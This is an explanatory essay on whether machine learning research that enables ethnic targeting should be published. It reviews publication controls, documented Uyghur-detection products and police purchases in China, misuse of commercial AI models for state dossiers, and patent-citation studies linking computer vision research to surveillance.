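# Should machine learning research that enables ethnic targeting be published?

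## What ethnic targeting is and where publication can be controlled

Ethnic targeting means singling out people for surveillance, detention or other treatment because of their actual or presumed ethnicity. Governments did this with identity papers and census records long before computers could analyse photographs. Machine learning, in which software learns patterns from many examples, has made it easier, mostly by analysing faces. The best known case is in China, where the authorities have used such software in their repression of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from the region of Xinjiang. Researchers at universities and companies publish much of the work behind this kind of software, including papers, collections of photographs and working programs, often for anyone to use. People disagree about whether universities, funders, journals and conferences should prevent some of that work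 from being published, and whether doing so would make anyone safer.

Very little of this research is useful only for ethnic targeting. A phone that unlocks when it recognizes its owner's face uses software that turns pictures of faces into lists of numbers, with similar lists for pictures of the same person. A police camera that flags members of a minority can use the same kind of list, and so can research meant to make the software fairer. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) tested how well people and programs match faces, with 78 questions of each type for each of 12 combinations of gender and skin type. One type of question showed a face and asked for the same person in a grid of nine, where the eight wrong answers had the same gender and skin type. Building that test required sorting faces by skin type, and an engineer needs a set of faces sorted this way to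 train a program to do the sorting.

### Recognition, classification and re-identification

Face recognition matches a face image to a known person. A phone compares the face only with its owner's, while a police system usually compares it with a whole database. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes between the two. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines identification as establishing who someone is by comparison with stored data on many individuals, and verification as a one-to-one check. A passage in the AI Act Explorer, an online edition of the law, classes unlocking a device as verification. Neither kind of recognition involves any ethnic category, but recognition can still serve ethnic targeting if people are selected for the database by ethnicity, for instance if a police force loads it only with the identity photographs of one minority.

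Ethnicity classification assigns a face image to an ethnic or racial category without identifying the person, so it works on strangers who appear in no database. The categories come from human judgment. For *FairFace* (2019), a face dataset balanced by race, gender and age, human annotators sorted faces into seven categories by eye. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) compared several classifiers and found that, within every racial category, they almost always agreed on some people but gave conflicting labels to pictures of others. Because the disagreements were concentrated on particular individuals, rather than spread evenly as random errors would be, a police force relying on such software would probably misclassify some people far more often than their neighbours. Detaining them for their presumed ethnicity would still be ethnic targeting, even if the label was wrong.

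The EU has banned some uses of ethnicity classification, but the ban does not settle what researchers may publish. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, it applies only when a system is on the market or in use and sorts individuals by inferring a characteristic such as race from their biometric data. It does not cover labelling or filtering a lawfully acquired face dataset, even for law enforcement. The Act's first chapter, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces as amended in 2026, also contains exemptions for research and a new provision on bias detection.

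Person re-identification finds the same person across different cameras, usually from body and clothing. The operator needs neither a name nor a clear view of the face. Researchers have used datasets such as Duke MTMC for this task, which *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) describes as live footage of students on a university campus. This task has no ethnic category either, but it lets the operator follow a stranger from street to street after a classifier has flagged them.

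### What a dataset, a paper and a model contribute

To build an ethnicity classifier, an engineer needs labeled face images and a method for learning from them. A published paper supplies the method and evidence that the task is feasible, which is often just as useful. A pretrained model is one that someone has already trained on a dataset and released for others to use or adapt. An engineer who adapts one gets much of the benefit of the original data without needing access to it, and avoids most of the computation.

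*Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) ranks eight grades of availability, from low to high: a mere idea, a concept paper, pseudocode (a program in outline), a detailed paper, training data, trained models, source code and a ready-made product. The less a researcher shares, the more skill an outsider needs to reach the same result. This ranking seems a fair guide for ordinary misuse, but the order can be wrong for a state. Chinese identity cards record the holder's ethnicity, so the police there have access to more labelled faces than any university could collect, and a published dataset may help them less than a good method would.

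*Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) is mainly about faked audio, video and text, but two of the obstacles it describes apply at least as well to research on faces. In the composition problem, two pieces of research that look harmless separately combine into something harmful. For example, a general face model from one laboratory could be combined with race labels that another laboratory collected for a fairness study. In the slow drip problem, research advances in steps so small that it is hard to say where the dangerous part began. Both problems make it hard to judge papers one at a time.

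### Who can stop a publication

There are six points at which somebody can stop a piece of research or slow it down, listed here roughly in order of time.

| Point of control | Who decides | What they can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research ethics board | The board responsible for the researchers' institution | Approve the study, require changes or refuse it |
| Funder | The grant agency and its reviewers | Attach conditions; cut or end the grant |
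| Preprint server | The author, in practice; the server's operators could intervene | Post the paper or hold it back |
| Journal or conference review | Editors or programme chairs, with advice from reviewers | Reject the paper, delay it or ask for changes |
| Release of data and code | The authors and their employer | Withhold, stage or restrict access |
| Retraction | The journal's editors and publisher | Withdraw the paper formally after publication |

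Ethics boards, known in the United States as institutional review boards (IRBs), have strong powers but a narrow remit. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), which covers research that US federal agencies conduct, support or regulate, a board can reject a study before it starts. But under the approval criteria in *45 CFR § 46.111* (2020), boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. The Justice Department's version of the rule, in eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, still included that restriction in July 2026. A board that followed it when reviewing a study of Uyghur faces would check whether the people in the photographs had consented and whether their data were safe, but would not consider what the police might later do to other Uyghurs with the result.

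The same federal rules exempt secondary research on publicly available identifiable information, which probably covers much of the work on photographs from the web. They also don't count authorised criminal-justice and national-security activities as research. SACHRP, a US federal advisory committee, recommended in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that boards also try to minimise risks to people outside the study, but boards can ignore this advice. Researchers can also disregard what a board has approved. The creators of the Duke MTMC dataset acknowledged breaking their approved protocol by filming outdoors and releasing the data without protections.

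Funders can ask how research might be misused, a question that American boards have to skip. The European Commission's guidance for applicants, *Potential misuse of research* (2021), lists surveillance technologies that could curtail civil liberties, and research that involves minorities, among the work most vulnerable to misuse. Applicants have to explain the risk and how they will reduce it, for example through a human rights impact assessment or caution in publishing the results. Reviewers can then write requirements into the grant agreement, and a researcher who breaches them may lose some or all of the money. But a laboratory with another source of funds doesn't have to go through this process.

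A preprint server is a website where researchers post papers before peer review, or instead of it. Hagendorff regards these servers as a possible obstacle to responsible disclosure because papers can appear there without thorough review. Hagendorff mentions mathematicians who were asked what they would do with an algorithm that broke common encryption, and who typically answered that they would post it at once. If a paper is already on a preprint server when it reaches a journal, an editor who rejects it withholds little more than the journal's approval and a place in its pages.

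Journals and conferences can still do more than accept or reject a paper. Hagendorff suggests that editors ask for staged or delayed publication while somebody examines the likely misuse. Some venues, including the large machine learning conference NeurIPS, assess submitted papers for ethical problems before publication. Researchers disagree about how far such powers should go. Hagendorff cites polling in which most researchers opposed letting editors reject a paper because reviewers worried about its social acceptability. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey of machine learning researchers in which those who knew more about AI safety, or gave it higher priority, were more likely to support a strong norm of seriously discussing a paper's ethical implications before publication. A committee's decisions may therefore depend about as much on its members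 as on its rules.

The people who create data and code decide whether to release them. Ovadya and Whittlestone break this decision into what to release, when, and to whom, which allows many options between releasing everything and releasing nothing. Researchers might publish a paper without the trained model, or share a dataset only with applicants they have checked. Such restricted release depends on recipients following the terms. *An Ethical Highlighter*, a paper by Cornell researchers, found that many dataset creators ask for non-commercial research use only but cannot enforce the condition once a third party has the files. It recommends reviewing requests case by case, which at least lets creators refuse before they share the data.

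Retraction is the last point at which publication can be controlled. A retracted paper is marked as such but usually stays readable. A journal can also take the milder step of issuing an expression of concern, a notice that a paper may be unreliable or improper. Neither step takes the knowledge back. Once a technology has become easy to get, nobody can generally undo that, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call the "access ratchet". A publisher can take away the credit, which matters to a scientist applying for a job but hardly at all to a police contractor.

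### Displacement

Displacement occurs when another route to the same use replaces a blocked paper, dataset or author. An author whom one conference rejects can submit to another. When creators withdraw a dataset, people may still use derived datasets that reuse, crop, clean or relabel the original images. Institutions in another country may have no comparable rule, and Ovadya and Whittlestone expect those who abandon a shared restraint, whom they call "defectors", to gain a competitive edge. A company can also do the work in-house and publish nothing, which leaves reviewers no control over it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute warns in *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) that closed publication may encourage people to recreate systems underground without proper controls. This could leave the targeted group worse off than open publication would, because outsiders could no longer examine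 what the police were using.

People who consider publication controls futile tend to treat displacement as certain. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, count this among the beliefs that divide the field: given enough motivation, some other group will probably develop and release the technology anyway. Hagendorff answers that the correct claim is only that "others might do it with a certain likelihood". That likelihood is a quantity one can at least try to estimate, and it fits into a simple formula:

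**Reduction in harmful use = share of that use relying on the item × chance the control blocks it × (1 − chance a substitute is found)**

The item can be a paper, a dataset or a model. As an illustration, suppose that 20 percent of the ethnic targeting being considered relies on a particular dataset, that a control has a 50 percent chance of keeping the dataset from the users, and that the users find a substitute 90 percent of the time. The control then reduces the targeting by 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1 percent. A perfect control would raise the reduction only to 2 percent, while halving the chance of a substitute and keeping the original control would raise it to 5.5 percent. The 90 percent figure is not an extreme guess. If the four routes to a substitute are independent, each needs only about a 44 percent chance of working for at least one to work 90 percent of the time.

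None of the three inputs is easy to measure, and two change with circumstances. The chance of blocking an item can be high before release and close to zero once copies have spread. The chance of finding a substitute depends on who is looking. Hagendorff notes that abuse becomes less likely where it requires scarce skills. A national police force can usually hire people with those skills, but a small force that buys whatever is on the market perhaps cannot.

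The formula leaves out delay, so it counts a substitute that arrives two years late as a full substitute, even though some people may have escaped detention in the meantime. Whittlestone and Ovadya point to computer security, where holding back news of a flaw gives engineers time to repair it. Hagendorff cautions that some machine learning research may have no "patch" to wait for, and faces look like a clear example because they can't be replaced. Here, a delay could at most give legislators and courts time to act, in countries where they are willing to.

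It also leaves out changes in norms. When a conference refuses one paper, other researchers may drop similar projects that no reviewer would have seen. Hagendorff argues that moral behaviour is contagious in this way, but the evidence is indirect, and two of the studies cited for it are about solar panels and sustainable diets. Norms could also shift for the worse. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute fears that organisations with a stake in a model could use "responsible" release as cover for suppressing findings about its risks. Research that exposes ethnic targeting could well be suppressed in this way.

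## Ethnicity detection in police surveillance

Judging how far ethnic targeting depends on published research requires knowing what the police have bought and used. The evidence is best for China, and most of it comes from company documents and government purchasing records. A product manual shows that a company offered ethnicity classification, and a signed contract shows that an agency ordered it. Showing that officers used it requires police records or witnesses, which are much rarer.

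### What companies offered

Several Chinese companies have developed software that the press calls a "Uyghur alarm". It classifies each face that passes a camera, and if the result is "Uyghur", it alerts the police or marks the image so officers can search for it later. IPVM, an American research and trade publication on video surveillance, found most of the documents that describe the software.

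Megvii, a large face recognition company, and Huawei, China's biggest technology company, tested Megvii's software on Huawei's equipment and wrote up the results in a report dated January 8, 2018, according to IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020). The report lists a "Uyghur alert" among the software's basic functions and records that the function passed. Huawei had marked the report confidential but left it on its own website, and deleted it after IPVM asked for comment. Huawei replied that this was "simply a test" with no real-world application. Megvii said its products were not designed to target or label ethnic groups, and would not discuss the document on the record. China's Foreign Ministry called IPVM's article "purely slander" and said the country used face recognition to prevent crime and improve "social management", without targeting any group. The test report is good evidence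 that the function existed, but it doesn't mention where anyone had installed the software.

Dahua, the world's second-largest maker of surveillance equipment, described a similar function in documents for police customers. In November 2020 an engineer, Serge Bazanski, found a label for Uyghurs in code that Dahua had published. Dahua took the code down and said it did not sell products with an "ethnicity-focused recognition function". Three months later, *Major camera company can sort people by race* (Los Angeles Times, 2021) described support documents for a Dahua police platform that referred to a "real-time warning for Uighurs" and another for "non-local Uighurs". A guide to a different policing tool included the category "Uighurs with hidden terrorist inclinations". *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (Healy, 2021), an expert report for the Uyghur Tribunal by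 IPVM's government director, dates two of Dahua's documents to December 2019 and March 2020.

Some coverage claimed more than these documents support. Biometric Update's *Investigation reveals Dahua biometric systems sent ethnicity warnings to Chinese police* presents the warnings as fact, but the Los Angeles Times, which worked from IPVM's screenshots, found it unclear whether anyone had deployed the features. Dahua's account has also shifted. On its American website, the company denied ever developing "solutions targeting any specific ethnic group", according to The Standard's *Chinese surveillance firm selling cameras with 'skin color analytics'*. On another occasion, according to Biometric Update, Dahua accepted that marketing language IPVM had found was authentic, but called it a documentation error.

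Hikvision, the largest manufacturer of surveillance cameras, has announced the end of its ethnicity classification more than once. At a conference in 2018, it demonstrated a function for spotting an unspecified "ethnic minority". In November 2019, IPVM found a camera listed on Hikvision's Chinese website that could supposedly tell Uyghurs from Han, China's majority, with at least 90 percent accuracy. Hikvision deleted the page, which had been online for about seven months, after IPVM asked about it. The company then told a Danish newspaper that it had removed a "recognition function" in a software update, and that the function had never focused on a single ethnic group. In *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled*, IPVM objected that Hikvision had offered no proof, and that the statement might refer only to the older "ethnic minority" function.

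That suspicion turned out to be reasonable. Hikvision claimed again in July 2022 that it had stopped, according to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023). Five months later, Chinese authorities awarded a $6 million contract for Chengmai County, in Hainan, that specified Hikvision face recognition able to pick out Uyghurs. Bitter Winter, a magazine on religious liberty, quotes the software's required outputs: "unknown, non-minority, Uyghur". IPVM obtained the signed 85-page contract, which is much stronger evidence of a purchase than exists for Huawei, Megvii or Dahua.

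Smaller suppliers also offered the function. Healy found it in a July 2020 software kit from the camera maker Tiandy, which listed "the Uyghurs" as a race next to "yellow", "black" and "white". A guide from Kingsoft, a cloud company, showed a sample face that the software rated as Uyghur with 48.7 percent confidence. Alibaba's version, which seems to have been for moderating online content, let customers submit a picture to check whether the face in it was Uyghur. Several of these companies also described ethnicity classification in patent applications.

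### What the police ordered

Chinese companies had a commercial reason to build ethnicity detection, because police specifications included it. In 2017 IPVM found a draft standard from the Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, that specified "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)". The ministry never published that draft, but a national standard published the same year included "ethnicity" and "skin color" without naming any group. Officially such features are only "recommended", but Healy quotes a supplier of the standards who advised treating the word as "mandatory".

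Local governments followed. IPVM listed 12 projects from January 2018 to October 2019, all outside Xinjiang, whose documents required software to pick out Uyghurs. The buyers included police in Beijing's Chaoyang district and in Gansu Province, a court in Yulin, and a unit of the armed police in Qingdao. The documents do not name the software's suppliers. IPVM later wrote that a dozen departments were "deploying" the software, but these records can't establish that, because a government can cancel a project or accept a system in which a required function doesn't work.

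It is unclear whether the function worked. The 2017 draft required only 70 percent accuracy. Suppose that a camera in eastern China sees 100,000 people, of whom 100 are Uyghurs, and that the software is right 70 percent of the time for Uyghurs and for everyone else. It will flag 70 of the Uyghurs and 29,970 other people, so about one alarm in 430 is correct. At the 90 percent accuracy that Hikvision advertised, about one alarm in 112 is correct. No police force could send an officer to every alarm. But an investigator could still use the software to search a day's footage for Uyghurs, because they would have to look at only 30 percent of the faces, or 10 percent at the higher accuracy. The people it flags by mistake would go into the same records.

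More recent purchasing records show a large market for surveillance in minority regions but contain less evidence of ethnicity classification. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the Washington research group C4ADS, covers Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Kondi finds that police are acquiring biometric technology that uses AI, mostly through domestic distributors, and that manufacturers under US sanctions, such as Hikvision and Uniview, still make much of the equipment. The dataset contains 346,298 procurement records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). The researchers located their documents by searching for terms commonly used within the surveillance system, including "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm". So officials or suppliers have used a phrase for an alarm covering every minority,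 not only Uyghurs, but the search term doesn't show how many contracts contained it.

Introvigne (2026), in *The Paper Trail of Repression*, explains that C4ADS searched for 165 Chinese terms and flagged records containing at least two, because a single term such as "big data" might appear in a tender for school computers. The search found 368 contracts in Xinjiang, and police were the listed buyer in 55 of them, or 15 percent. That share is smaller than one might expect, since Kondi calls the police the primary buyers across the four regions. Presumably many other bodies buy a few systems each. C4ADS acknowledges that the most sensitive contracts may never appear on government websites, so these counts are likely to be too low, and comparisons between regions are only indicative.

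### What the police are known to have used

The strongest public evidence that police used ethnicity classification on real people comes from a *New York Times* investigation by Paul Mozur in April 2019. According to a summary by Hong Kong Free Press (2019), the authorities had programmed face recognition systems to look exclusively for Uyghurs and keep records of their movements. Police were using the systems this way outside Xinjiang, including in the wealthy cities of Hangzhou and Wenzhou. In one month, a city in central China checked 500,000 times whether residents were Uyghurs. The government ministry contacted by the newspaper did not respond to its request for comment.

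The companies in the investigation were Yitu, Megvii, SenseTime, CloudWalk and Hikvision. The China Project's *'Automated racism'* reports that the police also used face recognition to look for drug users, people with mental illness and petitioners (people who bring grievances to the authorities). By then, SenseTime was backing away from its business in Xinjiang, a move the *Financial Times* described as a first for a major Chinese technology company.

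The software ran half a million checks, but none of the records show how many people the police stopped, questioned or detained as a result.

| System | Evidence of the feature | Evidence of purchase | Evidence of use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei and Megvii "Uyghur alert" | Test report, January 2018 | None public | None public; Huawei denies any |
| Dahua "real-time warning for Uighurs" | Company documents, 2019 and 2020 | Not for this function | Unclear |
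| Hikvision Uyghur/Han classification | Product page, 2019 | Signed contract, December 2022 | None public for this contract |
| Alibaba, Tiandy and Kingsoft | Product guides and software kits | None public | None public |
| Twelve local projects, suppliers unknown | Requirement in the project documents | Tenders and budgets, 2018–2019 | None public |
| Police system in a central Chinese city | Implied by its use | Implied by its use | 500,000 checks in one month |

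### Targeting without an ethnicity classifier

Police in Xinjiang hardly need software that guesses ethnicity from a face. IPVM's *Uyghur Students Targeted In PRC Police "Anti-Terrorism" Project* points out that identity cards already record ethnicity, so ordinary face recognition is enough.

ChinaFile's *'Because There Were Cameras, I Didn't Ask Any Questions'* (2020) describes how Vera Zhou, a University of Washington student, was stopped at a shopping mall checkpoint in China in the summer of 2019. Zhou put an identity card on the scanner and looked into the camera, an alarm sounded, and guards pulled Zhou aside. Zhou then remembered the usual trick of claiming to have forgotten the card and acting like a wealthy Han student when outside one's home police precinct. That trick works only if the checkpoint depends on the card, so it should be of little help against a camera that classifies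 faces accurately.

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the system behind such checkpoints, gathers data about people in Xinjiang and flags some of them to officials. Human Rights Watch analysed the app that officials use to enter details as minute as the colour of a person's car. The system links these details to the person's identity card number, and the app prompts officials to investigate the people the system has flagged. Face recognition is one of several inputs. Healy describes "wifi sniffers" that record the identifiers of nearby phones, which the authorities can associate with the people on camera.

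Police elsewhere have ordered systems that start from a list of people. A tender in Hangzhou, which IPVM also found, names "Uyghur students in colleges and universities" as "people of concern". The software was to calculate a terrorism risk score for each group and alert the police to "abnormal behaviors", such as unusual purchases, some uses of a VPN (software that hides internet traffic) or gathering at religious sites. Colleges already know which of their students belong to a minority. Hikvision won a project at Minjiang College that required alerts about these students during Ramadan, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Hikvision Wins Project Requiring Ramadan Alerts Against Minorities*.

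The police can also select people by place. Hikvision's $46 million contract in Moyu County, in southern Xinjiang, required a face recognition camera at the entrance of each of the county's 967 mosques. In a recording described in Axios' *Hikvision internal review found contracts targeted Uyghurs* (2023), Prosper, whose team reviewed Hikvision's Xinjiang business for the company, calls this the most concerning of its five projects there because the contract "identified Uyghurs". Dahua's contracts were larger. IPVM's *Evidence of Dahua's Involvement In Xinjiang Surveillance* counts nearly $1 billion across five projects, which included building police stations. These contracts were for surveillance in general, and do not show that anyone bought the "real-time warning for Uighurs".

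There is some evidence of consequences for this route, but not for Uyghur alarms. Allen-Ebrahimian (2022), in *China*, reported IPVM's finding that police had deeply integrated Hikvision cameras into a programme for tracking and detaining Uyghurs and other groups in Xinjiang. The Intercept's *Revealed* (2021) drew on millions of leaked police files, including some from an automated system that distributed intelligence reports to officers in Ürümqi, the regional capital. However, ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed about 76,000 procurement notices from 2004 to May 2020 and concluded that coordination between China's surveillance systems was partial and their efficacy uncertain. No single database held everything, although ChinaFile also found officials around the country working to connect the systems.

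### Outside China

The clearest example of race classification in a product outside China comes from Australia. Daniel Lewkovitz, who runs a security company there, was using Dahua's desktop software to search footage for the police in a criminal matter when he noticed a filter for race. The Los Angeles Times reports that some users could apply the filter to old footage and future recordings. Lewkovitz's company decided to stop working with Dahua. An ordinary commercial customer had the function, but there is no sign that the Australian police asked for it or used it. Dahua did not answer the newspaper's questions or justify the filter.

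Dubai and Abu Dhabi also run city-wide surveillance on Chinese systems from Huawei and Hikvision, according to reporting by Mozur and Adam Satariano relayed in The China Project's *Xinjiang and the global rise of mass surveillance* (2023). The presence of these systems is not evidence that either city has used them against a particular ethnic group. The article also points to the two journalists' work on how Israel polices Palestinians, another population that the authorities can identify from official records without classifying faces.

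### General-purpose AI models

Evidence since 2025 suggests that state security bodies are also using a different kind of tool, commercial AI models that can write, summarise and search, to compile files on people. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) summarises a September 2026 misuse report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had disrupted a suspected operation, based in China and aligned with its government, that used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators asked for dossiers, investigative leads and daily situation reports. Their targets included the Central Tibetan Administration (the Tibetan government in exile), Tibetan advocacy groups, Catholic cardinals in Asia, the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan and followers of Falun Gong.

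The operators gathered birth dates, immigration dates and social media accounts, and collected floor plans and photographs of religious buildings. Only part of this is ethnic targeting, because they chose people mainly for their religious or political roles. They had the list of targets before they used Claude, so it did not have to work out anybody's ethnicity. Claude saved them time. A team that used to need several analysts for one dossier could perhaps write many more, including on people previously considered too minor for a file.

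OpenAI has reported a related case in which a person associated with Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit reports on operations against dissidents and foreign political figures. Both companies could detect the misuse because their models run on systems they control. They lose this ability when an agency runs a model itself. Jamestown's *Technology Archives* lists an October 2025 analysis by Sunny Cheung of how China's military and public security systems use DeepSeek, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The analysis concerns adoption in general and is not evidence of ethnic targeting.

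China's Ethnic Unity Law, in force since the summer of 2026, may create more demand for ethnicity detection. It makes Mandarin the basic language of instruction and forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, argue that only AI could supply the labour to enforce rules this broad, and note that few people have studied the question. Their argument is plausible, but it is still a prediction about how the law will be enforced.

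### What these systems needed from public research

Labelled faces are probably harder to obtain for a Uyghur alarm than general methods for analysing faces, which anyone can find in published papers. Healy describes ethnicity classification as a significant investment separate from face recognition, and estimates that a company would need thousands of labelled Uyghur faces and probably thousands of hours of work. A public dataset of such faces could have saved a company much of that effort. Researchers were making such collections. When Mozur publicised the *New York Times* investigation, one of the illustrations was a sample of Uyghur faces from a published paper. The Xinjiang Documentation Project at the University of British Columbia has collected academic papers on surveillance, including some that researchers wrote with the Xinjiang Police College.

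Companies could also produce the labels themselves. Hikvision advertised jobs at a "Hikvision Xinjiang Research Institute", where staff would live and work in an armed police camp in Ürümqi and spend most of their time labelling images and video. Applicants had to be Han. When IPVM asked about the advertisements, Hikvision deleted them, denied that the institute existed and said the jobs were for commercial customers. Healy cannot tell which projects the labelling was for. If it was for ethnicity classification, withholding a university's dataset would have done little to hinder Hikvision.

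Checkpoints and watchlists rely even less on research on ethnicity. They depend on accurate face recognition, which phone makers, banks and airports also want, and on government records that no journal or conference controls. They also don't need the most advanced hardware. C4ADS (2026) found that the chips specified in government documents about vocational schools in Xinjiang, which critics describe as sites of indoctrination and detention, fell below the threshold for US export controls. The dossiers written with Claude needed no research on faces or ethnicity. Almost none of the harmful use in these cases relies on ethnicity-labelled faces, so restricting such datasets could hardly reduce it.

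That share is unknown for the alarms themselves. The test report, product pages and tenders describe what the software should do, but not which images companies trained it on or which papers their engineers read. Patents are more informative because they often cite earlier research by name.

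## How computer vision papers feed surveillance patents

An inventor who applies for a patent has to disclose the "prior art", the earlier patents and publications that bear on whether the invention is new. From these references, researchers can see which papers the inventors of surveillance technology knew about. Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues did this for computer vision, the field of software that interprets images and video, in *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), which *Nature* published in 2025. They concluded that surveillance patents draw on nearly the whole field, including work with no obvious connection to watching people. If so, a rule against papers that name an ethnic group would miss most of what a surveillance company takes from the literature.

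### Reading 200 documents and searching 23,000

The study covers the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the field's most influential conference, from 1990 to 2020. Kalluri and colleagues used an existing citation database to link more than 19,000 CVPR papers to more than 23,000 patents that cite them. A manual check found that over 99 percent of the database's links were correct, but that it contained only 78 percent of all existing links.

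A six-person team of computer vision experts and outsiders read 100 papers published since 2010 and 100 patents that each cited one of those papers. For each document, they recorded the most specific kind of human data that the technology extracts.

| What the technology analyses | Papers (of 100) | Patents (of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parts of the human body, most often faces | 35 | 27 |
| Whole human bodies | 36 | 38 |
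| Human spaces, such as homes, offices and streets | 18 | 16 |
| Other traces of people, such as preferences or location | 1 | 5 |
| Unspecified "images", "objects" and the like | 9 | 13 |
| Only non-human things | 1 | 1 |

The first four rows add up to 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents, the study's best-known results. The team also looked for technologies that keep data entirely under the control of the person it describes, and found none.

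Some coverage overstated these numbers. The headline of Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* adds that most computer vision research "is for spying on people". But the team sampled only papers cited by at least one patent, and the rest of the field may look different. The team also defined human data very widely, counting one paper because it splits a scene into objects and uses a picture of an office as its example. Counting only bodies and body parts reduces the figures to 71 percent of papers and 65 percent of patents. That is still a clear majority, but it includes software that stops a car from hitting a pedestrian. Luca Soldaini, a co-author of the study, defended the wide definition in 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings* by pointing out that police have requested footage from self-driving cars.

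For the full set of patents, the team used a keyword test. While reading, they collected words that indicate surveillance, checked each word in ten random patents and dropped the unreliable ones, such as "store", which often referred to computer memory. Some of the 57 words on the final list, such as "surveillance", "prisoner" and "facial recognition", strongly suggest surveillance, but others are common words such as "hand", "office", "ad", "man" and "purchase". A patent that contains any of the 57 counts as a surveillance patent, and a paper counts as used in surveillance if at least one such patent cites it.

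By this test, the number of papers used in surveillance patents rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. Patents cited 664 papers from the 1990s, and surveillance patents cited 50 percent of those, or about 330. Patents cited 2,327 papers from the 2010s, and surveillance patents cited 79 percent of those, or about 1,840. Most of the increase came from patents citing more papers overall. If the share had stayed at 50 percent, the number would still have risen about 3.5-fold. The increase in the share is better evidence that the field moved towards surveillance, and it is smaller but not trivial.

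The pattern is also widespread. Kalluri and colleagues found that at 74 percent of institutions with at least ten papers cited in patents, most of those papers were cited in surveillance patents. The same was true of 83 percent of countries and 69 percent of subfields. The subfields include "background subtraction" and "computer graphics", whose names don't refer to people. According to Trinity College Dublin, where a co-author works, the institutions that contributed most were Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University, MIT, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

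### People as "objects"

In computer vision, "object detection" means finding things in a picture, and those things often include people. One paper in the sample states that its "objects" include human body parts. A patent refers to "objects such as people and vehicles". Another paper describes its contribution as improved object classification and never mentions humans in its text, but a figure lists "person", "people" and "person sitting" among the classes in tiny print.

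Kalluri and colleagues call this language obfuscating because it makes a paper about watching people look like a paper about things in general. Kalluri told 404 Media that patent lawyers had described a concerted effort to establish in law that "object" could mean a human. Some of the usage probably arose because the same software finds people, cars and dogs, and its makers need one word for all three. Whatever the motive, the usage makes research harder to screen. A conference that searched its submissions for words about people or ethnic groups would miss the paper with "person sitting" in its figure.

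### How far a citation can be trusted

The keyword test can miss surveillance patents or flag harmless ones. A patent might contain "hand" only in the phrase "on the other hand", or "office" only in "Patent Office". Checking ten patents per word should catch a word that usually misleads, but small errors add up over a long list. If each of the 57 words had an independent 1 percent chance of appearing in a harmless patent, the test would count 44 percent of harmless patents as surveillance.

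The test also seems to miss a lot. It flagged more than 11,000 of the 23,000 patents, a little under half, whereas the human readers found human data in 86 percent of their sample. That sample contained only recent papers, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is wide. Kalluri and colleagues describe their keyword counts as lower bounds, which is plausible for patents that involve people in some way, but doubtful for surveillance in the ordinary sense and more doubtful still for ethnic targeting. "Ethnicity" and "caste" are on the keyword list, but the totals combine all 57 entries, so a patent for showing advertisements to shoppers counts as much as one for sorting faces by race.

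Even a correctly classified patent may not have needed the paper it cites. Applicants have to disclose similar earlier work whether or not they used it, and patent examiners add more references. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2023) traces patents that cite research on human-computer interaction and calls a citation a "necessary but not sufficient" step towards industrial impact. It reports interviews in which 36 inventors rated 44 percent of their patents' citations to science as important or very important, and another 34 percent as background. If computer vision is similar, more than half of the citations in Kalluri's data are to papers the inventors did not consider important.

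A patent's citation of a paper doesn't show whether the invention would have been impossible, or come much later, without that paper, which is what matters for publication controls. Even an important paper may be replaceable. An inventor who built on one face detection method could perhaps have used any of several others.

Patent citations also depend on how easy a paper is to find. *Discoverability matters* (Maddi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) found that patents disproportionately cite papers from highly visible, established outlets, even though those papers were no closer in content to the inventions than papers from less visible journals. CVPR is among the most visible venues in computer science, so its visibility may account for some of the citations its papers receive.

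Other evidence suggests that citations understate how much patents rely on research. *Knowledge flows from science to AI technology* found that only about 13 percent of AI patents from 2002 to 2006 cited any scientific publication in a large database, rising to 22 percent for 2012 to 2016. Some of the remaining patents presumably drew on science too. A company can download a pretrained model and use the research behind it without reading or citing the paper. The same study found only 182 citations added by examiners, so examiners are probably not inflating the numbers for AI.

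Patents are also a poor guide to what companies sell, since companies patent inventions they never build and keep others secret. And they appear years after the papers they cite. Kalluri and colleagues allow three to four years for this lag, while Cao and colleagues found an average of 10.5 years in their field. By the time a worrying use appears in a patent, the paper has been public for years, so patents can inform general rules but not a decision on whether to publish a particular paper.

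### Who sponsors the conferences

In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) examined sponsorship rather than citations. They listed the companies and research institutes that sponsored the field's three leading conferences, CVPR, ICCV and ECCV, between 2004 and 2024. After they removed publishers, universities and others outside the industry, 469 sponsors remained. They searched each sponsor's website, the wider web and six databases for evidence of military or surveillance work.

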